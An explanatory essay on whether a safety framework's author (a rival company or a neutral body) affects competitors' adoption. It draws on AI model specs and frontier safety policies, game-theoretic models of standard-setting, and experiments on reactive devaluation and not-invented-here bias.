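# Does who writes a safety framework affect whether rival companies adopt it?

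## What it means for a safety framework to have an author

A safety framework is a written set of rules or procedures that a company says it will use to find and limit the dangers of its products. Once one company publishes a framework, its competitors can adopt it, copy it under another name, write their own, or wait for a version from a neutral organization, one that does not compete with them, such as a standards body, a nonprofit or a government agency. Economists, psychologists and scholars of regulation have studied parts of this decision. The question here is how far that choice depends on who wrote the framework.

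A recent case shows why it is hard to tell from events whether authorship affects adoption. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, maintains the Model Spec, which sets out how its AI models should behave, including whose instructions take precedence, what the models should refuse, and how honest they should be. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 version, placed the text in the public domain under a CC0 license, so any developer, including competitors, may use or adapt it. In January 2026, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, published *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for its Claude models, under the same license.

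OpenAI and Anthropic could each have used the other's text for free, but neither did. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in 2026, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that it was still built from rules of action, while Anthropic's document emphasizes character and virtue. He thought the contrast had, if anything, widened. Other developers also had access to both texts. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence collected up to June 2026, found no detailed specification at Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Meta had none either, but had promised to write its own "model spec".

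AI companies do sometimes use a competitor's text. The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew openly on the rules DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow, as well as on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A developer might also pass over the Model Spec for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. It may think rules are the wrong way to shape a model, train its models by a method the text does not suit, or see no benefit in publishing anything. The record of who published what is consistent with all of these explanations.

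### Drafter, issuer and steward

"Author" covers three roles. The drafter writes the text, the issuer puts its name on it, and the steward controls later changes. One company often fills all three roles, but they can be split.

Suppose engineers at Alder, a maker of delivery robots, write a procedure for stopping a robot when a child runs into its path. A trade association publishes the procedure under its own name, and a committee with a seat for every manufacturer votes on amendments. Alder is the drafter, the association is the issuer, and the committee is the steward. Birch, a competitor, sees no rival's name on the cover, but if its managers learn that Alder drafted the procedure, they may still look for clauses that suit Alder's sensors.

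If a university laboratory drafted the same text but Alder published it and kept the right to revise it, Birch would have less reason to suspect a slant in the current text and more reason to worry about the next edition. Alder could shorten the permitted stopping distance in a year when only its own brakes can meet it. A rival may dislike the issuer's name because it belongs to a competitor, suspect the drafter of slanting the content, or fear later changes by the steward. Putting a nonprofit's logo on a text that Alder drafted and can still revise would address only the first concern.

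In AI, too, the drafter of a framework can differ from its issuer and steward. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written example frameworks that it describes as "illustrative only". A company that started from one would be the issuer and steward of a text that a neutral body had drafted. SaferAI, another nonprofit, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disclosed this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which ranked G42's framework third out of twelve. Sometimes nobody could confidently name the drafter. Anthropic, for example, credits its constitution to many people inside and outside the company and to several Claude models.

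A CC0 license lets anyone copy a framework's text, but the original author still controls the official version. A competitor that copied the Model Spec in February 2025 would have seen OpenAI publish four more versions by the end of the year, and each time would have had to choose between adopting OpenAI's changes and maintaining a separate document.

### What a frontier AI safety policy contains

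A model spec describes how a model should behave, whereas a frontier AI safety policy describes how the developer will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what safeguards those risks require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous enough to need new protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR examined, was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers test for such abilities before release and often during training, and seven policies commit to bringing out the model's full abilities so that the tests do not underestimate them. All twelve include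 safeguards against misuse of a released model, and eleven include security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy. Nine policies provide for halting release if the protections are not ready, and eight provide for halting development. All twelve also provide for updating the policy and for some form of accountability, such as a responsible officer, board review or an outside audit.

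### What counts as adoption

A rival can adopt a framework nominally, by signing or publishing it, or substantively, by changing what it does. The gap between the two can be large. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted seven signatories among the nine companies in its index. Five of the seven had published a policy, and two, Anthropic and Meta, had substantially implemented theirs. For Anthropic, this is based on the company's own survey response.

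A company's conduct is harder to observe than what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their example of a company doing less is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results) although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. How far a company falls short may depend on how demanding the promise is. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan writes that developers under pressure to prove that their models follow a model spec may make the spec vaguer, or leave out the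 behavior that is hardest to instill. A count of published texts would not show these changes.

Unattributed copying, in which a company uses the content of a rival's framework under another name, is even harder to measure. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. One OpenAI threshold covers "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, and one Microsoft threshold covers a medium-skilled person with, for instance, a scientific education. Copying would explain the similarity, but so would a shared adviser or separate teams of experts thinking about the same weapon. A count of acknowledged borrowing will therefore miss some copying, and a count of every resemblance will include some that arose in other ways. CC0 makes copying harder to trace because it doesn't require credit.

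The timing of these outcomes also matters. A company may reject a framework in its first year and adopt it in the third, or publish a policy within weeks and take years to carry it out. A framework that a neutral committee takes three years to write may prevent less harm than a rival's framework that half the companies adopt at once, even if every company adopts the committee's within a month of its release.

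### The ideal test

To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter would offer the same text to the same rivals at the same time and change only the author's name. Write *Y*ᵢ(*n*) for what company *i* does within a year if the framework reaches it under the name *n*, where *Y* might be 1 for substantive adoption and 0 for anything less. The effect of neutral authorship on that company is

*Y*ᵢ(neutral) − *Y*ᵢ(rival).

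No one can observe how the same company would first respond to a text under each of two names, because after seeing it under one name, the company is already familiar with the text. Researchers usually address this by randomly assigning names across many companies and comparing average adoption. A competitor's name could make adoption more or less likely than a committee's name would. It could increase adoption if, for example, the competitor is known for technical skill.

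Frontier AI is a poor setting for testing whether a framework's author affects its adoption. There are perhaps a dozen companies, they already know who wrote what, and each watches the others, so one company's decision to sign influences the next one's. Changing only the name on the cover would also measure just the effects of the issuer's prestige and of companies' dislike for it. It would miss the effect of changing the steward, who will hold power over the text, and a company can have sound business reasons to care about that. A full test would therefore keep the wording the same and vary these roles one at a time.

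### What spoils real comparisons

Without such a test, a gap in adoption can be mistaken for an effect of authorship. Stelling and colleagues built an imaginary framework by combining the best score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each of 65 criteria. It scored 54%, against a median of 18% for the real ones, so the typical company had left most of its competitors' best clauses unused. The gap is widest in risk governance, at 75% against 20%, where the clauses concern such things as board risk committees and internal audit. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had these for decades, so AI companies could have taken them from sources that do not compete with them. Mostly they did not, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The cost of such measures, or an unwillingness to be bound by them, explains this at least as well as a reluctance to borrow from rivals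 does.

Another problem with comparing a rival's text to a neutral one is that the texts themselves differ. A body that needs the consent of many members tends to settle on what the least willing will accept, so its text is often weaker. Suppose that, out of ten companies, three adopt a rival's strict framework and seven adopt a standards body's mild one. If four would have adopted the strict text from the standards body, then authorship explains one of the four extra adoptions and mildness explains the other three. But neutral texts are not weaker in every clause. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories give the regulator each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers, while the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI disclosed none to the public for its deployed models.

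Neutral versions also tend to come later. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from an AI policy institute, describes the Code as formalizing a practice that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted. Formal European standards are not due until August 2027 or later. This delay can bias a comparison in either direction. By the time the neutral text appears, some companies have built procedures around their own documents and will resist changing them. Others have learned from the mistakes of companies that moved first and can comply more easily.

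Government pressure also influences adoption. Signing the Code lets a developer demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, but because the law gave them a reason to sign, nobody can attribute their signatures to the Code's neutral authorship. Neutral authorship and legal pressure together still did not persuade Meta, which declined to sign. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may write a policy because of that law without having any view about whose policy came first.

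Network effects are the remaining difficulty. A standard, such as a shared format for reporting incidents, is worth more to each user the more others use it. Adoption by others also matters for expensive safeguards, though for a different reason. Chan points out that a developer might take on an expensive process only if it knows that others are trying to do the same. A neutral body that gathers ten signatures on one day gives developers that assurance in a way that a company posting a document on its own website does not. Developers would then be signing more because others were committing at the same time than because the body was neutral, and a company that persuaded its rivals to commit together might do equally well.

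Every existing body of evidence has at least one of these problems, but not all have the same ones. Economic models hold the text constant and show when a competitor would gain by refusing it. They give the direction of an effect under stated conditions, but give its size only with realistic numbers. Experiments come closest to the ideal test because psychologists can show people the same proposal under different names, but a volunteer rating a proposal risks much less than a company changing its product. Statistical studies of standards bodies and software foundations follow many real firms, sometimes through a change of steward that leaves the text nearly unchanged. These studies are prone to selection bias because companies choose which projects to hand over and may choose the ones already likely to spread.

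Industry codes are most useful for studying what happens after companies sign, when adoption in name and adoption in practice diverge. Case histories preserve the order of events and sometimes the reasons people gave at the time, but they cover few cases. The AI record covers the companies and frameworks in question. Chan thinks it likely that Anthropic's 2023 policy motivated other developers to publish similar ones, which would mean that a competitor's authorship did not stop the idea from spreading. We can't tell from this whether those developers would have moved faster, or committed to more, if someone else had written the first policy.

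## What economic models predict when a rival writes the standard

Economists have mostly studied this problem in technical standards, such as plugs and data formats, where firms gain from choosing the same design but each wants that design to be its own. Their models show when a company would refuse a competitor's standard even if it didn't dislike the competitor, and when a neutral body would make matters worse.

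### A worked example

In the example of Alder and Birch, the competing makers of delivery robots, suppose a common safety framework written by Alder is worth 10 to Alder and 10 − *p* to Birch. The penalty *p* covers everything Birch loses because a competitor wrote the text, such as clauses that suit Alder's sensors, the risk of unwelcome amendments, or embarrassment. Without a common framework, each company gets 5. A neutral body could produce a version worth 8 − *c* to each, where *c* is the value lost by waiting for it. The neutral version starts at 8 because a compromise suits Alder less well than its own text does.

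Birch accepts Alder's text only if 10 − *p* is more than 5, so *p* must be below 5. Both companies accept the neutral version only if 8 − *c* is more than 5, so *c* must be below 3. With *c* = 1, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch adopts Alder's text, *p* = 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Birch refuses Alder's text, *p* = 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both adopt the neutral version | 7 | 7 | 14 |

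Neutral authorship therefore lowers the total by 2 points at *p* = 4 and raises it by 4 points at *p* = 6. These totals count only what the companies get. A stricter text might benefit pedestrians more even if both companies like it less.

The table assumes that Birch has only one text to consider. If Birch expects a neutral version to follow, it will compare Alder's text with 8 − *c* rather than with 5, and will wait whenever the penalty *p* is more than 2 + *c*. With *c* = 1, Birch waits if *p* is above 3. At *p* = 4, Birch would have adopted Alder's text if it expected no other version, but now it waits, so Birch gains 1 point and Alder loses 3. Announcing a neutral process can therefore delay a framework that rivals were about to accept.

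Alder's choice also depends on *p*. At *p* = 6, Alder gets 7 from a neutral version and 5 if Birch refuses, so it has a reason to hand over its framework. At *p* = 4, Alder would rather keep the framework. If companies mostly give away frameworks that rivals would have refused, neutral authorship will look less effective in the data than it is. The bias is the opposite when companies hand over projects that were already likely to spread.

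### Committees and races

In the example only Alder has a framework, but often both companies have one. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) analyzes this situation for compatibility standards. Two firms each prefer their own standard, but either would rather adopt the other's than end up with two. In a committee, the firms negotiate before making any choice they can't undo, and each holds out until one gives in. In a market race, they commit without negotiating. If one commits first and the other follows, they share a standard. If both commit at once, each is stuck with its own.

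If both firms insist on their own standard in a committee, they lose time but can meet again, whereas in a race they lose the common standard. The committee therefore reaches agreement more often, but it takes longer because firms lose less by holding out when there will be another meeting. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee still did better than the race after they counted the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but either can break off and commit to a standard, did better than the committee alone. One firm's commitment ends a deadlock because the other would then rather follow than stand apart. The more the firms care about agreeing, relative to getting their own way, the more the mixed system resembles a committee.

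*A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards* (Delaney and Driouchi, 2024) disputes that the committee is generally better. In its model, payoffs are uncertain and firms choose when to move. A firm that expects to gain by moving first should commit, and the others should follow. If no firm has that advantage, perhaps because nobody yet knows whether the standard will pay off, the firms should negotiate.

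Their formulas also show that a race can often fail to produce a common standard when both firms want to lead. Suppose a firm gets 10 for leading, 6 for following and 5 if both commit to leading, and that they try again if neither commits. In equilibrium, each firm commits with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between leading and following, (10 − 6)/(10 − 5), or four-fifths. They reach a common standard only one time in three. If following is worth 9 instead of 6, they succeed eight times in nine. In the first case, each firm's expected payoff is 6, the same as if it had given in at the start. Delaney and Driouchi find that negotiating in a committee likewise leaves each firm with no more than it would get by conceding.

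Tossing a coin at the outset would give each firm 8 on average. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, note that Farrell and Saloner's analysis already implied that an immediate random choice beats the committee when the firms are in symmetric positions.

A coin toss picks a winner regardless of quality, but Farrell and Simcoe also study firms that privately know how good their own proposals are. The firm with the better proposal holds out longer and wins, but only after a delay. The delay is proportional to the firms' vested interest, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the winner's share of the value and *L* is the loser's. If the winner gets 10 for every 5 the loser gets, *v* is 1. If the loser gets 8 instead, *v* falls to 0.25 and the firms settle in a quarter of the time. Anything that reduces the loser's disadvantage, such as a limit on the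 fees a winner can charge for its patents, speeds up agreement.

A neutral participant can help here without writing anything or knowing which proposal is better. It lets the firms argue long enough for weak proposals to drop out, then picks one of those left at random, so the chosen text would still be one company's own. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that this participant could be a government agency with a deadline, a committee member with a deciding vote, or a large customer.

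When everyone expects a particular firm to set the standard, the others may give way immediately. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had this position in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications. A safety framework written by such a firm could therefore spread faster than one written by a committee, even though the firm is a competitor.

Unlike companies with incompatible plugs, companies with different safety frameworks may lose little, because two robots can share a sidewalk while following different stopping procedures. If each company got 9 rather than 5 without a common framework, Birch would refuse Alder's text at any penalty above 1, and neither company would accept the neutral version. These models fit best where companies benefit from doing the same thing, as with a shared format for reporting incidents, or where they will accept an expensive safeguard only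 if their competitors do too.

### Choosing who vouches for the framework

Alder could also keep its name on the framework and ask an outside body to certify it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies how the sponsor of an idea chooses among certifiers, some more sympathetic to sponsors than others. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the idea, but its approval is more persuasive.

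Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out a simple version of the model. Users get *a* + *b* + *k* from adopting a proposal and zero from keeping what they have, where *a* is the strength everyone can see, *b* is hidden quality, and *k* is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes, such as free licensing. The sponsor chooses a certifier and how much to concede. The certifier then discovers *b* and decides whether to endorse the proposal, and users adopt it if they expect to be at least as well off as before.

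Suppose *a* is −2, *b* is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4, and the sponsor earns 4 if users adopt. A friendly certifier, which gives the sponsor's profit as much weight as the users' benefit, endorses the proposal if −2 + *b* + 4 is at least zero, which means *b* is at least −2. Given an endorsement, *b* averages 1, so users expect the proposal to be worth −1 to them and refuse it.

The sponsor can fix this by going to a tougher certifier. One that gives profit half as much weight endorses only if *b* is at least 0, so users expect *b* to average 2, and the proposal is just good enough to adopt. However, the chance of an endorsement falls from three-quarters to a half. The sponsor can instead stay with the friendly certifier and give users a concession worth 1, which reduces its profit. If *a* were 2, the sponsor would need neither, because users would adopt the proposal without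 an endorsement. Sponsors with weaker proposals therefore use tougher certifiers and make larger concessions. For a safety framework, a concession might mean removing a clause that suits the author's product or giving up control of amendments.

Two things limit how far this pattern carries over. First, it depends on having many certifiers to choose from, and Chiao and colleagues show that it can reverse when there are few. A friendly certifier approves proposals easily, so it may have to demand large concessions before users will trust it, while a strict one may ask for little in order to attract strong proposals. Second, a certifier has to be acceptable to both sponsors and users. *Certifying New Technologies*, a later paper, finds that a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives users' interests enough weight, which may deter sponsors.

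The simple model is also limited because its users don't compete with the sponsor. A certifier can assure Birch that Alder's stopping procedure works, but Birch also cares whether the procedure will help Alder sell more robots. To settle that worry, Alder would have to change the text or give up control over it.

### Rules that cost competitors more

Birch's worry about the text can be entirely rational. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed how a dominant firm can profit from a measure that makes production more expensive for everyone, including itself. Higher costs lead its smaller competitors to sell less or charge more, which lets the dominant firm raise its own price. The measure is profitable if, at the firm's current output,

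rise in the market price > rise in the firm's own average cost.

Suppose a new rule requires manufacturers to test every robot at an approved site. One manufacturer, Alder, already owns such a site, so the rule costs it 2 per robot, while its competitors must pay 10. If competitors can supply as many robots as customers want at their new cost, the price rises by 10 and Alder makes 8 more on each robot it sells. If customers are less willing to pay and the price rises by only 5, Alder still makes 3 more. Alder gains even if every competitor stays in business, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

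A voluntary framework has no such effect on a company that ignores it. But a widely adopted framework may become compulsory, either by law or because large customers require it, and this is a danger for Birch. Suppose Birch's adoption would raise the chance of the framework becoming compulsory by 25 percentage points, and the compulsory rule would reduce Birch's payoff by 12. The expected loss of 3 is then part of *p*, even if Birch's managers admire Alder.

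Changing the rule's terms can remove this kind of distrust, but not bias. Birch should drop its objection if the rule lets it share a test site, even if Alder's name stays on the cover. It should keep objecting if a nonprofit issues the rule unchanged. A company that simply disliked taking ideas from Alder would object to the first version and accept the second.

Established competitors might also welcome an expensive framework. Salop and Scheffman show that if an industry is hard to enter and customers have few alternatives, a measure that raises all the existing firms' costs can increase the industry's total profits. This happens when the price rises by more than the firms' average costs, so that customers pay for the measure. In that case, Birch might readily sign Alder's framework.

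This strategy is easy to suspect but hard to prove. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins describe an American antitrust case against large oil companies accused of squeezing independent gasoline sellers. Scheffman, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, had to find a theory to support the accusation, but the data showed that the independents were gaining market share, partly because the large companies were selling them more fuel. Scheffman and Higgins also caution that the theory doesn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary competition, which often puts rivals at a disadvantage. Similarly, a safety rule may cost Birch more than Alder because Birch's robots are more dangerous.

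### What adoption signals

A company can also publish or adopt a framework to tell customers, regulators or rivals something about itself, which is called competitive signaling. The signal is informative only if it costs a careless company more than a careful one. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a robot until it passes certain tests. Complying costs a careful company 2 and a careless one 6, because the careless company's robots keep failing. If a company earns an extra 4 when customers believe it is careful, the careful company will publish the framework and the careless one won't. If a vague framework costs either company only 1, both will publish it, and customers can't tell them apart. And if nobody checks compliance, the careless company can publish the strict framework too and then ignore it.

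Chiao and colleagues analyze a similar problem, in which the sponsor of a standard may be hiding a patent application. An honest sponsor's pending patent would improve the standard, while a dishonest sponsor's would cover something users need to make the standard work properly, so the sponsor could charge them for it later. Only the honest sponsor can gain from disclosure, but disclosing also reveals its plans to competitors. If the harm from this is small enough, the honest sponsor discloses and users can tell the two apart. Otherwise, both stay silent. Similarly, a careful AI or robot company might keep its test results private because they would help competitors, and outsiders could not then tell it apart from a company hiding bad results.

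Once Alder has sent a credible signal, a careful Birch has a reason to match it. If Birch would look careless by staying silent and lose the reward of 4, it gains by spending 2 on the same safeguards. But Birch doesn't have to use Alder's name. If Birch openly adopts Alder's framework, customers may conclude that Alder leads on safety and Birch follows. If giving Alder that credit costs Birch 1.5 and writing an equivalent document costs 0.5, Birch will write its own.

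A company that endorsed a rival's finished design would give the rival a head start in the market as well as credit. Farrell and Simcoe quote a participant in standards work who described competitors asking, "Why should I endorse something that you're ready to ship".

Companies face more pressure to match a rival when customers or regulators reward safety and can check who provides it. The fear of conceding leadership is stronger between close competitors of similar standing, especially if writing a separate framework is easy. A small company that nobody expects to lead gives up little by using a larger competitor's framework, and may benefit from the larger company's reputation. Companies also have more reason to openly adopt a rival's framework if outsiders can't tell whether two differently worded frameworks are equally strict, because using the same text removes that doubt.

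A neutral version spares Birch from crediting Alder, but it can also remove Alder's reason for doing the work. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a company that knows its proposal will become the standard has twice as much incentive to improve it as one facing a coin toss between two proposals. A long contest between the companies reduces the incentive further. If Alder expects a committee to take over the framework and the credit, it may write a worse one or none at all. Alder also may not want every competitor to adopt the framework, since following it would no longer make Alder stand out, but if the safeguards are expensive, Alder will want its competitors to pay for them too.

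### Predictions that evidence can test

If companies refuse a framework because it would strengthen a competitor, authorship should matter less to complementors, which sell products that people use together with the author's. A battery maker loses nothing if Alder's framework becomes the standard, and may sell more batteries. The general aversion to outside ideas that psychologists have studied would affect both battery makers and robot makers.

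A rival that fears later amendments should also be more likely to adopt a framework if the company that wrote it gives up control than if only the name on the cover changes. If adoption jumps when only the name changes, the more likely explanation is prestige, dislike of the original company, or reluctance to credit a competitor. Reluctance to give credit would also mean that large competitors rewrite the framework while small ones adopt it openly, so its content would spread further than its name.

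Neutral authorship should make no difference when the author's identity doesn't disadvantage rivals, as when the text gives its author no advantage and anyone can keep using an old version. It also shouldn't help when the safeguards themselves are too expensive. If Birch must pay 7 to comply with either text, but gains at most 3 from Alder's and at most 1 from the neutral version, it will refuse both. A law that compels every company to adopt the same rules would also eliminate differences in nominal adoption, though companies might still differ in how well they comply.

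Having a neutral party write the framework should slow adoption if rivals would have accepted a recognized leader's text at once, or if they wait because a neutral version has been promised. The delay should be longest in committees whose members have the most to lose if another member's proposal wins. Once the neutral text is ready, more companies may sign it than would have signed the leader's. If they sign because it is vague enough for careless companies to meet with little effort, the extra signatures should do little to change what companies do.

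## Experiments and surveys on ideas that come from a competitor

In the economic models, Birch turns down Alder's framework when adopting it would leave Birch worse off. But Birch's managers might think less of a good stopping procedure just because Alder came up with it. Psychologists and management researchers have looked for this reaction among citizens, engineers and managers. Some found it, while others found that managers prefer an idea from a competitor to the same idea from a colleague.

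### Changing only the name on a proposal

The experiments closest to the ideal test come from research on peace negotiations and concern reactive devaluation, which means rating a proposal lower because an opponent made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses it as a barrier to settling disputes, and *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tests it with plans from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the 2002 paper's first study, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

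Political views, as well as nationality, affected whom people saw as an opponent. Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, thought that a proposal from their own government, which was dovish at the time, was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries. Similarly, some employees of a company may see a competitor as an opponent, while others see it as a group of fellow engineers.

Marking down an opponent's proposal can be reasonable because, as Ross and Maoz both recognize, the opponent's support is evidence about the proposal's worth when people are unsure of it. Birch might likewise suspect that a clause suits Alder's sensors. Maoz and colleagues' third study examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. If they do, a rival's name should reduce support most when a framework is vaguely worded. Birch could read "a safe distance"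 as whatever distance suits Alder's brakes, but it would have less room to interpret "four meters" that way.

These experiments compared an opponent's name with the participants' own side. To predict how a framework will spread, we'd want to compare a rival with a neutral body. The gap that Maoz and colleagues measured has two parts:

own − rival = (own − neutral) + (neutral − rival).

Suppose Birch's managers would rate a text 7 out of 10 under Birch's name and 5 under Alder's. If they would also rate it 7 under a committee's name, a neutral author would close the whole gap. If they would rate it 5 under the committee's name, the gap comes entirely from fondness for their own work, and a neutral author would not raise the rating.

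A rival's comments on a text may change how readers see it, even if its author is neutral. In another of Maoz's experiments, *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had proposed. Their rating of the concession depended on whether they read that the other side had accepted or rejected it. Alder's public reaction to a committee's framework could therefore change what Birch thinks of it.

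### The not-invented-here effect

The not-invented-here effect is the rejection of an idea because it came from outside the group, whatever its merit. Hannen, Antons and Piller (2019), in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in External Knowledge Absorption and Open Innovation*, define it as "a persistent decision-making error" that arises from a biased attitude. By that definition, a company that rejects a framework for not fitting its products is not showing the effect.

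Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied 50 project groups in the research laboratory of a large American corporation. Engineers' folklore held that a team whose membership stays the same for years comes to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field. Katz and Allen asked managers to rate the technical performance of the projects they knew on a seven-point scale, with an average of 4.7 managers rating each project. They then sorted the groups by how long members had worked on the project, with ten groups in each band:

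| Average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

The decline among long-standing groups persisted, though it was weaker, after Katz and Allen allowed for the engineers' ages. They smoothed the data and fitted the curve

rating = 4.89 × *t*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*t*),

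where *t* is the average time on the project in years. The curve peaks at 2.7 years. Katz and Allen credited the rising factor, *t*^0.27, to people learning to work together. They thought the falling factor, *e*^(−0.10*t*), might reflect the not-invented-here effect, but it could equally stand for boredom, outdated skills or anything else that makes an old team worse.

For one randomly chosen day a week over 15 weeks, Katz and Allen had the laboratory's professionals report whom they had spoken to about work. Among the 30 groups whose members had averaged at least 2.5 years on the project, those that had been together longer talked less with outside professionals (a correlation of −0.32), as the folklore predicts. But members of these groups also talked less with each other, whereas Katz and Allen had expected a closed team to draw together.

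Losing touch with outsiders also did little to explain the fall in performance in the 12 development groups. The correlation between time on the project and performance was −0.39, and it was still −0.42 after Katz and Allen controlled for contact with outside professionals. It shrank to −0.20 when they controlled for contact with the corporation's other divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing. With so few groups these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that development teams suffered more from losing touch with colleagues in other divisions than with outsiders.

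The study is only indirect evidence that people reject outside ideas, because Katz and Allen never gave the groups an outside idea to see whether they would use it. The results also don't isolate contact with competitors, since the outside professionals in the data included people at universities, consulting firms and professional societies.

Estimates of how common the effect is depend heavily on the question asked. Wentz, in an *MIT Sloan Management Review* article, cites a survey of 565 innovation projects around the world in which only 16% were entirely free of not-invented-here syndrome. Projects with more of this bias were less likely to succeed. But in a German survey of 905 manufacturers, only 90 said that internal resistance of any kind had delayed, canceled or prevented an innovation project over three years. Many teams may complain about outside ideas without delaying or stopping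 a project.

### Resistance inside companies that learn from competitors

*In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* (Hussinger and Wastyn, 2011) used that German survey to compare sources of knowledge. Companies reported whether knowledge from competitors, from suppliers or customers, or from universities and other research institutions had led to a new product or process between 2000 and 2002. Companies that had used outside knowledge of any kind were not significantly more likely to report internal resistance. However, those that had used competitors' knowledge were 35% more likely to report it, a difference of a few percentage points, since only a tenth of the companies reported any resistance. There was no significant increase for the other sources.

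They explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. A competitor does the same work, so employees who accept its knowledge may feel they are admitting that it does the work better. A university has a different kind of expertise, so its engineers can be right without making the company's engineers look worse. On this theory, a neutral author should have an advantage over a rival even when both offer the same text and it favors nobody.

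The evidence for that advantage is weaker than the headline result suggests. In Hussinger and Wastyn's statistical model, the coefficient for competitors' knowledge was 0.27, against 0.10 for suppliers and customers and 0.02 for research institutions. Only the coefficient for competitors differs significantly from zero, but this doesn't show that it differs from the other two. The gap between competitors and suppliers or customers is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.19 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

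The contrast is sharper among the 230 most profitable companies, whose returns on sales were above 7%. They reported more resistance when they used knowledge from competitors (coefficient 0.79) and less when they used knowledge from suppliers and customers (−0.67). Hussinger and Wastyn reason that employees of a successful company identify with it more strongly and defend its reputation harder. But only 8% of these companies, or about 18, reported any resistance, so a few different answers could have changed the result.

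The survey also counted knowledge from a competitor only if it had led to a new product or process. Every company in that category had therefore used a competitor's ideas despite any resistance, and the most profitable companies had done so more often than the rest (31% against 22%). A company whose staff had blocked every idea from competitors would have been recorded as not using them, so the measured effect could be too small. The survey didn't link resistance to particular projects either, so employees may have resisted a new accounting system while welcoming a competitor's manufacturing technique.

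### When managers prefer a competitor's idea

*Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) describes a company that lost interest in a competitor's ideas after buying the competitor. Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad-buffet restaurants, admired a smaller chain called Zoopa. While the two competed, Fresh Choice tried pizza and roasted chicken like Zoopa's, borrowed from its restaurant design, and used its training materials to make employees more service-minded. In 1997 it bought Zoopa, partly for its ideas. Fresh Choice's managers then began to criticize Zoopa's food costs and waste, and concentrated on cutting its spending. Within three months, all three Zoopa general managers who had joined the company had left.

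Xerox cut off funding for a web-based document service that its own researchers had developed. When an outside company, Impresse, began offering something similar, Xerox sent two managers to study the company as a possible partner or acquisition.

Menon and Pfeffer also ran a survey that varied the source of an idea while keeping business results similar. They asked 110 MBA students to imagine running a hotel chain and to evaluate two managers. One had introduced services from another hotel in the chain, and the other had introduced services from a chief competitor. On a scale from $0 to $100, the students gave the first manager an average bonus of $42.31 and the second $57.10. They also rated the second manager as more creative and competent, and thought that manager had gained more status by learning.

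The students may have given part of this premium for the manager's effort rather than for the source of the idea. They thought the manager who learned from the competitor had made more effort, which is plausible if a competitor's methods are harder to discover. Each student also saw both managers, which made the difference in source obvious.

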